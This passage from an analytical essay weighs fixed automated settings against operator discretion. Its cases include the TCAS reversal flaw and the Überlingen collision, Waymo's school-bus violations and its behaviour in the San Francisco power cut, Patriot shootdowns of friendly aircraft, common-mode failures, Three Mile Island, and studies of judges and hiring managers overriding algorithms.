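| July 2004 to February 2007 | Testing and revision of the proposal | 31 |
| February 2007 to July 2008 | Completion of the standards for version 7.1 | 17 |
| July 2008 to December 2015 | European rule-making and installation | 89 |

Part of the first period was spent finding someone in America to take up the matter. RTCA, which writes the American technical standards for TCAS, had dissolved the responsible committee in mid-2001, and the FAA had phased out its TCAS office. Chludzinski writes that this left no clear mechanism for dealing with the flaw. In her acknowledgements, she credits Ann Drumm of Lincoln Laboratory and Steven George of the FAA with persuading RTCA to revive the committee, which met again in April 2004. It took four years to get an institution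 to consider a decision, after a few months for attribution.

The testing, by contrast, probably justified most of the 31 months it took. The first full proposal also included a remedy for a related problem that engineers had seen only in simulations. Lincoln Laboratory found that this remedy worsened the results when both pilots obeyed, so the designers withdrew it. They later dropped another adjustment because it helped in some encounters but did harm in significantly more. If airlines had installed the 2004 version at once, they would have introduced a new flaw while fixing the old one.

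Even the final version of TCAS, 7.1, involved a trade-off. Lincoln Laboratory examined about 8.4 million simulated encounters that FAA engineers had designed to test TCAS at its limits. Where one pilot ignored the command, version 7.1 prevented 648 near-collisions that occurred under version 7.0 but introduced 40 new ones. Where both pilots obeyed, it prevented no additional near-collisions and introduced 23, mostly involving an uncommon combination of equipment. Because the encounters were chosen to be difficult, these counts don't measure the risk on real flights.

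Installation was the longest step, and no airline could have started it before the standards existed. Version 7.0 was the only equipment that fully met the international standard, so European rules in effect required airlines to fly with the flaw. Chabert and Drévillon compared schedules for replacing version 7.0, using the estimated risk from this flaw and a second one, an ambiguous command that some pilots misread. For each schedule, they estimated when a first collision would become likely, counting from January 2009.

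With no upgrade, the date was September 2011. Fitting version 7.1 only to new aircraft moved it eight months later, to May 2012. With a start in 2009 and a deadline at the end of 2013, the date was July 2012 if most airlines waited until the last months and October 2015, more than three years later, if they upgraded steadily. Chabert and Drévillon considered the late rush closer to what had happened with past changes.

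The actual European deadline, 1 December 2015, was almost two years later than the latest one modelled. New aircraft needed version 7.1 from March 2012. The worldwide deadline for existing equipment was even later, 1 January 2017.

### How often the flaw mattered

*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, October 2006) counts 12 known events since the end of 2000: eight in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. (Chabert and Drévillon count eight in Europe besides the Überlingen collision, so the total may be 13.) Most of the events were found because somebody was looking for them, and every programme that monitored for them found some.

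The risk estimate rests on very few of these events. One major European airline had two between April 2001 and May 2002 while flying 30,190 hours a month, or about 4.7 events per million flight hours. The analysts put the chance that an event ends in a collision at 0.46%, based on how close the aircraft came in the observed cases. Multiplying this by the event rate gives 22 collisions per billion flight hours, or one every four years at Europe's traffic of about 12.5 million flight hours a year. The tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by equipment is one per billion flight hours.

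The rate is uncertain because it is based on only two events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 17 events per million hours. Europe would have had about 59 events a year at the central estimate, and seven even at the bottom of the interval. The monitoring programmes found eight in about five years, so they missed most of the events if the estimate is even roughly right.

Better data later lowered the estimated risk. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) found two events in about 3.4 million flight hours of British and French traffic from 2009, roughly an eighth of the airline's rate. It revised the combined risk from the reversal flaw and the misread command from one collision every three years to one every seven and a half. Over the 188 months from the working paper to the European deadline, the expected number of collisions fell from five to about two,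 and somewhat fewer once airlines' upgrades are counted. The revised risk was still about ten times the tolerable rate, so replacing version 7.0 was still justified, though less urgent.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, just over two years after EUROCONTROL's working paper, a Boeing 757 flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west were both at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. According to Chabert and Drévillon, the controller was late in telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. As they began to descend, their TCAS commanded them to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing crew followed a TCAS command to descend.

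The Boeing crew then received a TCAS command to descend faster and followed it. The controller, who had heard no acknowledgement from the Tupolev, repeated his instruction. The Tupolev crew acknowledged it and descended faster, despite a TCAS command to climb faster. The aircraft descended level with each other, without TCAS reversing either crew's command, and collided at 34,890 feet.

One reading is that the Tupolev crew caused the collision by not following the TCAS command to climb. If they had climbed while the Boeing descended, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other. They descended because the controller urgently told them to, twice, but the TCAS advice was right from the start.

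The accident can also be read as TCAS failing the Boeing crew, who did everything it commanded and collided with the other aircraft. A reversal would have changed their command from descend to climb. Chabert and Drévillon state in their summary that version 7.1 could have avoided the accident, but in their detailed account they say only that a reversal might have prompted action to avoid it. The more cautious wording is better, because the Boeing crew would have had to stop a fast descent and climb within seconds. EUROCONTROL also sponsored the development of the fix, so it had some interest in showing what the fix could do.

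Both readings are correct. The first is a reason to train pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, and the second is a reason to change the software, because some crews will disobey TCAS however they are trained. Before the collision, EUROCONTROL's analysts knew how the second failure could happen.

### Why freedom to deviate would not have helped

TCAS complicates the case for letting operators depart freely from a faulty setting, because its reversal flaw usually mattered when one crew was already disobeying its instructions. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European traffic, which Zeitlin and colleagues report, TCAS 7.0 reduced the risk of a near-collision to 2.0% of what it would be without TCAS if both crews obeyed. If only one obeyed, the figure was 23.1%. The fix, in version 7.1, lowered this to 20.2%. Getting the second crew to obey would therefore have reduced the risk by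 about seven times as much as the fix did.

A rough calculation shows what a general right to deviate might have done. In Chabert and Drévillon's model of European pilots, about 80% respond to commands. Suppose that crews decide independently and that TCAS gives no protection when neither responds. The risk would then be about 13% of the risk without TCAS under version 7.0, and about 12% under version 7.1. If a right to deviate reduced the response rate to 60%, the risk would rise to about 28% with no change to the software.

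A pilot who can see the other aircraft may sometimes know better than TCAS. But to deviate safely, the Boeing crew at Überlingen would have needed to know that the Tupolev was descending and would keep descending. If they had guessed wrong and climbed just as the Tupolev crew began to obey, they would have caused the same collision, with both aircraft climbing instead of descending. The commands are useful because they coordinate two crews who cannot consult each other, and either crew can break that coordination by improvising.

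The software had to allow for pilots who disobeyed commands, because regulators could not have enforced obedience well enough to make the fix unnecessary. The fix has no benefit once pilots follow about 99% of commands, but Zeitlin and colleagues considered that rate unrealistic, and later measurements support them. In the 2009 British and French data, pilots failed to respond, or responded in the opposite direction, to 14% of commands to climb or descend at cruising heights and 26% at lower heights around airports. These pilots already had a duty to obey, so repeating the rule would not have closed a gap that large.

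Withdrawing version 7.0 while the fix was in preparation would also have been a mistake. Even with one crew ignoring it, TCAS removed about three quarters of the risk in the European simulations, and the previous version couldn't reverse commands between equipped aircraft. The regulators were right to keep the flawed version in use and to require pilots to follow it, but they took too long to replace it.

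### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

A company that updates its vehicles over the internet should be able to shorten the last step from years to days. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is both vendor and deployer of its cars and decides what their software does. The closest equivalent to an operator is a remote agent who answers questions the cars send when they need help.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights or stop signs, and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses* reports that news of the incident led the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, which showed Waymo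 cars doing the same as early as the first week of classes in August. The district had therefore been recording the fault for weeks before anyone there noticed it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo knew of the problem by 5 November at the latest, when it wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve it. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November.

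Three days later the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district had documented 19 violations by then, and its lawyer said that five of them came after the letter of 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in Government Technology. The five violations show that Waymo's reassurance was premature. They are weak evidence about the update itself, since some or all may have happened before Waymo finished installing it.

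Waymo refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its software fixes were sufficient and its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo described the fault as a software issue that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. On 10 December it filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

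Waymo's fix was meant to lower the chance of harm per exposure, while the district wanted to remove most of the exposures until the fix was shown to work. Keeping the cars off the road for about eight hours on school days would have cost Waymo a good deal of business, but it would have worked even if the software fix failed. Unlike switching off TCAS, pausing the cars would not have taken away any protection, because a running robotaxi does nothing to protect children near a bus. The district had no power to impose a pause, whereas aviation regulators had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

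Waymo's best argument is that passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. If Waymo's cars were safer per encounter with a school bus, suspending them could have made things slightly worse. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than robotaxis, so comparing total violations doesn't show which is safer. Peña also said the cars met school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but he gave no figure for Austin and no rate for human drivers.

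### Violations after the fix

CBS News reported that by late January 2026 the Austin total had reached about two dozen violations, at least four of them since the November update. None had involved a collision. The district repeated its request and said it was exploring legal action, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

The rate in Austin seems to have fallen, from 19 violations in roughly three months to at least four in roughly two, with the winter holidays in between. That fits Waymo's claim of a "material improvement", although the numbers are small and the district's buses may have met more or fewer Waymo cars in the second period. The continuing violations also support the district's complaint that the fix did not fully work. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that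 Waymo met the district in December, after completing the update, to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. This suggests that the company was still working out the cause a month after it had installed the update.

One of the January violations had a cause that no update to the car's driving would have removed. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigators. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

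No rule required the agent to give the wrong answer, and the software had recognised that the object might be a stopped school bus. A count of violations after 17 November would make this event look like a failure of the software fix, but it points to a need for better training for agents, or a rule that a car stays put while a stop arm is out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

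NHTSA can compel a recall, and it was not satisfied with the first one. In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing as stating that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis* gives the same account. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

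The fault, or another that produces the same behavior, clearly persisted after the update. The update may still have helped. Incidents were observed for much longer after it than before it, so a majority could fall in the later period even if the rate per encounter had dropped sharply. In the Austin figures to January, only about a sixth of violations came after the update, so NHTSA's majority must include many incidents from other cities or later months. Waymo's statement about citations doesn't settle whether the update helped, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a ticket.

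NHTSA's total is not public. To judge the fix, the agency would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after 17 November, how many times they failed to stay stopped, and how many of those failures followed an answer from a remote agent.

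## Fixed settings in changed conditions and across many sites

The reversal flaw in TCAS was in the software from the day airlines installed it. A setting can also become faulty later, when the conditions its designers had in mind no longer hold. If the hypothetical hospital opened a heart unit, the share of its patients on beta-blockers might rise from one in 20 to one in two. The model and the alarm threshold of 70 would be the same as before, but the score would be unreliable for ten times as many patients.

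### When an alarm is worth acting on

Suppose a system gives a calibrated probability *p* that a danger is real. "Calibrated" means that of all the cases it rates at 70%, about 70% turn out to be dangerous. Acting when there is no danger costs *F* (a false alarm), and failing to act when there is one costs *M* (a miss). The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

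*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 10%. The harm from a false alarm, *F*, should include indirect harm, such as staff responding more slowly after too many false alarms.

If the score were a calibrated probability, the rule would justify the ward's threshold of 70 only if calling the emergency team needlessly were 2.3 times as bad as leaving a deteriorating patient without help. Nobody believes that, so either the score is on an arbitrary scale or the vendor set the alarm far too high. The hospital could reasonably ask which is true.

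A threshold that was right can become wrong if the consequences of errors change, or if the danger becomes rarer or more common, which changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. In an illustrative case, an air defence system detects 95% of missiles and mistakes 0.1% of aircraft for missiles.

| | One missile per aircraft | One missile per 4,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,000 | 4,000 |
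| Missiles | 4,000 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | 3,800 | 0.95 |
| False alarms | 4 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99.9% | 19% |

The radar and the software are identical in both columns. An operator who learned to trust the alarm under the first conditions would be wrong on about four alarms in five under the second. To make 99.9% of alarms correct again, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 aircraft to one in 4 million.

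Even at a 19% chance of a real missile, the crew should fire under the threshold rule if letting a missile through is more than about 4.2 times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft. It may well be if the missile is heading for a crowded camp, but somebody has to make that comparison. At 99.9%, the comparison hardly matters, because firing is the right choice almost however the two harms are weighed.

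### How Patriot came to run automatically

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from an older system called Safeguard, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. The Army built Safeguard to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a miss would be catastrophic and there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, so mistakes are more likely and have worse consequences.

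The Army seems to have understood this at first. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, units used that mode against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for people to direct each interception by hand. Hawley writes that apparent success against the Scuds led the Army to trust the mode more than it should have. He also considers the mode badly designed for supervision because it gave operators few chances to influence a decision to fire.

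The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that by 2003 Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1.

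The illustrative rates exaggerate how often Patriot fired in error. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 41 false alarms in 41,000 sorties, but Patriot made only two mistaken engagements, though crews may have dismissed other false alarms before firing. The other nine of its 11 engagements, or 82%, were correct. That ratio mixes kinds of target, because all nine missiles were ballistic and Patriot mistook one of the two aircraft for a different kind of missile. Still, with about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. At one fatal mistake per million observations, two or three losses would be unsurprising.

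### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence.

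Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile partly because of its flight profile. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria are sensible for a battery that might fight anywhere, but they were a poor choice for one near a friendly air base, where aircraft regularly descended towards it.

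The missing reply should have been a separate safeguard, but two IFF channels failed. The Tornado's encrypted channel had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. An unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used could not help, because the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it was relying on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this had contributed to the difficulty in getting the codes, and that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off in this way, not that it was in automatic mode.)

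US Central Command's investigation emphasised the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail, so rules that allow a crew to destroy any steeply descending aircraft with a dead transponder are unsafe even if every crew follows them perfectly.

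Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry thought that Patriot would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference affects how much blame the crew deserve. They might have questioned the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but could do little in ten seconds except accept or reject what the screen showed.

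The rules permitted the Patriot operators to fire but, according to the British account, did not compel them to. Their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Army had deliberately instilled this over-trust, so a right to hold fire would have made little difference without different training.

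### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a safeguard. Units could leave Patriot in automatic mode but had to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier after a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. By Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found White's aircraft instead of a missile and killed him.

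US Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version the shootdown was a deliberate decision based on bad information, whereas in Hawley's the officer had not decided to fire. Unlike the published summary, Hawley's account explains why a safeguard introduced only days earlier failed, but he was not there and wrote it 14 years later. In both accounts, Patriot's operators believed they were dealing with a real missile.

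If Hawley is right, the standby order made Patriot safer only while everyone remembered which mode it was in. "Ready" removed the last barrier to firing in automatic mode, though it would have been a harmless preparation in semi-automatic mode. Semi-automatic mode would have provided the second look more reliably, but it was too slow for ballistic missiles.

After this second loss, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, took away the units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That stopped further mistakes, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Until then, Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop,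 so the new rule did no harm, but the Air Force could not have known that when it made the rule.

### What the Army knew about misclassification

The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. Hawley's 2007 report, which draws on about 20 years of assessments and test reports, says that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying the objects it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades. Operators' training and procedures did not cover it either, and users continued to believe that Patriot would not make such errors. The developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

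IFF had a similar history. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted channel had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.

Testers and developers therefore had evidence of the misclassification problem, but the crews who would have to catch the errors largely did not. This isn't quite lock-in, because the crews had no doubts about the classifications to act on, and freedom to deviate could not have helped them until they knew what the tests had found.

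Hawley had given a more general warning in a 1992 paper, which argued against relying on the automatic mode. He recalls that a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is weaker evidence than the test reports because it is his own recollection and the paper drew mainly on general research on automation. His 2007 report is more credible because it also criticises his own colleagues, the Army's human-factors specialists, for failing to raise the alarm.

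The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That is reasonable when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, but it will not be enough if operators cannot do the job. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix many of the 2003 problems, his team still saw the same kind of mistaken engagements far too often.

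### When every site fails together

According to Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 incident, as reported by The Washington Post, matching reports from the two batteries and the command centre made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Their growing confidence would have been justified if the reports had been independent. With the illustrative rates and one missile per 4,000 aircraft, one alarm has a 19% chance of being correct, but two independent alarms about the same object have a 99.6% chance. If both alarms have the same cause, such as software that misreads the flight path in the same way, the chance is still 19%. The batteries were the same type of equipment observing the same sky, so their agreement was probably much weaker evidence than it seemed.

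When many units fail at once because they share a fault, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same alarm software and each has a 1% chance of losing it on any given day. On average there is one failure a day, whether the hospitals fail independently or all together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, is very different:

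- independent failures: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99
- simultaneous failures: 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99

If the hospitals fail independently, at most two fail on most days. If they fail simultaneously, none fail on 99 days in 100, and all 100 fail on the remaining day. Real systems fall between these extremes, but even a correlation of 0.1 between any two hospitals raises the variance in the number of daily failures from about 1 to about 11.

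Simultaneous failures usually do more total harm than the same number of independent ones, because sites usually depend on the same limited help. Suppose a vendor serves 100 hospitals, each of which fails once every 100 days on average, and its engineers can restore five a day. If the failures are independent, more than five happen on the same day only about once in five years. If they are simultaneous, all 100 hospitals fail together every 100 days on average, and 95 have to wait. A vendor that looked only at its average of one failure a day could wrongly conclude that it had five times the staff it needed.

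Uniformity also has an advantage here. If a shared setting fails at a hundred sites at once, the problem is hard to miss and one correction may fix them all, whereas different faults at each site would have to be diagnosed separately.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this dependence of many institutions on one algorithm as "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than any member's own judgement and never breaks down. Employers who all use one ranking overlook the same applicants, some of whose strengths might be noticed if each employer judged separately.

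Buying from different vendors may not solve this. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These results come from test questions and a CV-screening task, so they don't show how often two hospital alarms would fail together. They are a good reason to measure that before counting a second vendor's product as a backup.

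### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis all had the same policy for dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that the cars then wait until a remote agent replies.

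This policy worked for several hours. Some signals were dark from noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with them at first. Around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars sat stopped at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than they can be answered. If the remote agents can answer 40 requests a minute (Waymo's real capacity may be quite different), they keep up with 35 a minute. At 50, the backlog grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Cars miles apart, each following a cautious rule, then delay one another because they need the same few people.

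The threshold rule explains why caution stopped being worthwhile. If crossing wrongly is 999 times as bad as waiting 15 seconds for an unnecessary confirmation, a car should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.1%. If the wait grows to ten minutes and becomes proportionally worse, the threshold rises to about 4%. It should arguably rise further, since each request also makes other cars wait longer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The policy had not changed, but it became unsuitable because the fleet had grown and the outage was large.

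Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The number of stops overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well. But the failures were concentrated in the early evening, which an average over the day does not show.

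*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted on behalf of the agency and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending rides did not remove the cars already in the streets.

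The filing argues for stricter regulation and is not a regulator's finding. The agency admits that it cannot easily separate the cars' effects from those of the outage in its records, and says that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Its strongest evidence is the ambulance delay and the hotline calls, because they involve identifiable cars and calls. These incidents and Waymo's own description of the backlog are convincing evidence of common-mode failure, although the shared queue contributed as much as the shared driving policy.

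Waymo had some warning about the hotline. The agency says that during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. This gave the company reason to check how its human support would cope with a larger emergency, though it doesn't prove that Waymo knew its cars' confirmation requests could overwhelm its agents.

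Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes address the cause, and Waymo can apply them to the whole fleet quickly. But a mistake in the new policy would also reach every car. During the outage, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that crosses more decisively must still recognise an officer telling it to stop.

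KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that city supervisors who questioned Waymo in March 2026 were not convinced that its promised changes were sufficient. The SFMTA wants state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. A useful exercise would simulate requests from hundreds of cars at once and measure how long the last car waits, because testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem with the old policy.

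## The case for forbidding deviation

Regulators were right to make pilots obey TCAS while it still had a known fault, and many organisations would extend that reasoning to every system they run. The general argument has four premises:

1. Deviations do more harm than good on average.
2. Nobody can pick out the good deviations beforehand.
3. Uniform conduct has value of its own, because other people rely on it.
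4. The setting authority corrects faults soon enough.

If all of these hold, an organisation does best to forbid deviation and leave the setting authority to deal with faults. This is true even if operators are careful. Some deviations save lives, but under these conditions an organisation can't allow them without accepting more harm from the others.

### Whether deviations do more harm than good

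On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode an emergency cooling system that was working properly, and about half the reactor core melted.

A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open for more than two hours, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. After about two minutes, the emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it. That level was rising because steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. The operators concluded that the system had too much water, shut off one pump and cut back the other.

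A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on. This finding is the classic evidence for the view that people should leave automatic protection alone. The operators were trained and were acting on an accurate reading, but they still misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

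Three Mile Island is a weaker argument for obeying procedures. The operators' training had warned them not to let the pressuriser fill up, and the commission found the plant's procedures confusing enough to lead them to do what they did. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake in 1977 without serious consequences. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The Three Mile Island operators therefore overrode a sound automatic system partly because of a known fault in the instructions for overriding it. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred operators of similar reactors from overriding the emergency pumps unless their readings showed that the coolant was well below boiling point.

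One accident cannot show how overrides turn out on average, and people remember an override that ended in disaster better than one that prevented it. Bail decisions are better evidence because courts make thousands of them and record what the defendants do next. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

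A judge who overrides the algorithm may just be more lenient than its designers, which is a difference of preference and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

Here *M*(judge) is the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released. *M*(algorithm) is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. If Δ is positive, the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

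The algorithm's rate is hard to obtain, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly all defendants below a given score and others released fewer. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released.

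On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. With 83% of defendants released, that is roughly 750 additional cases of misconduct. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

Hiring managers have a similar record. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and 445 managers who could see the ratings made about 91,000 hires. An "exception" meant hiring an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% less time in the job, or about six days less given the median stay of 99 days.

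Hoffman and colleagues found no sign, in output per hour at six of the firms, that those managers were choosing people who would work faster before they left. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than that red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could easily be chance.

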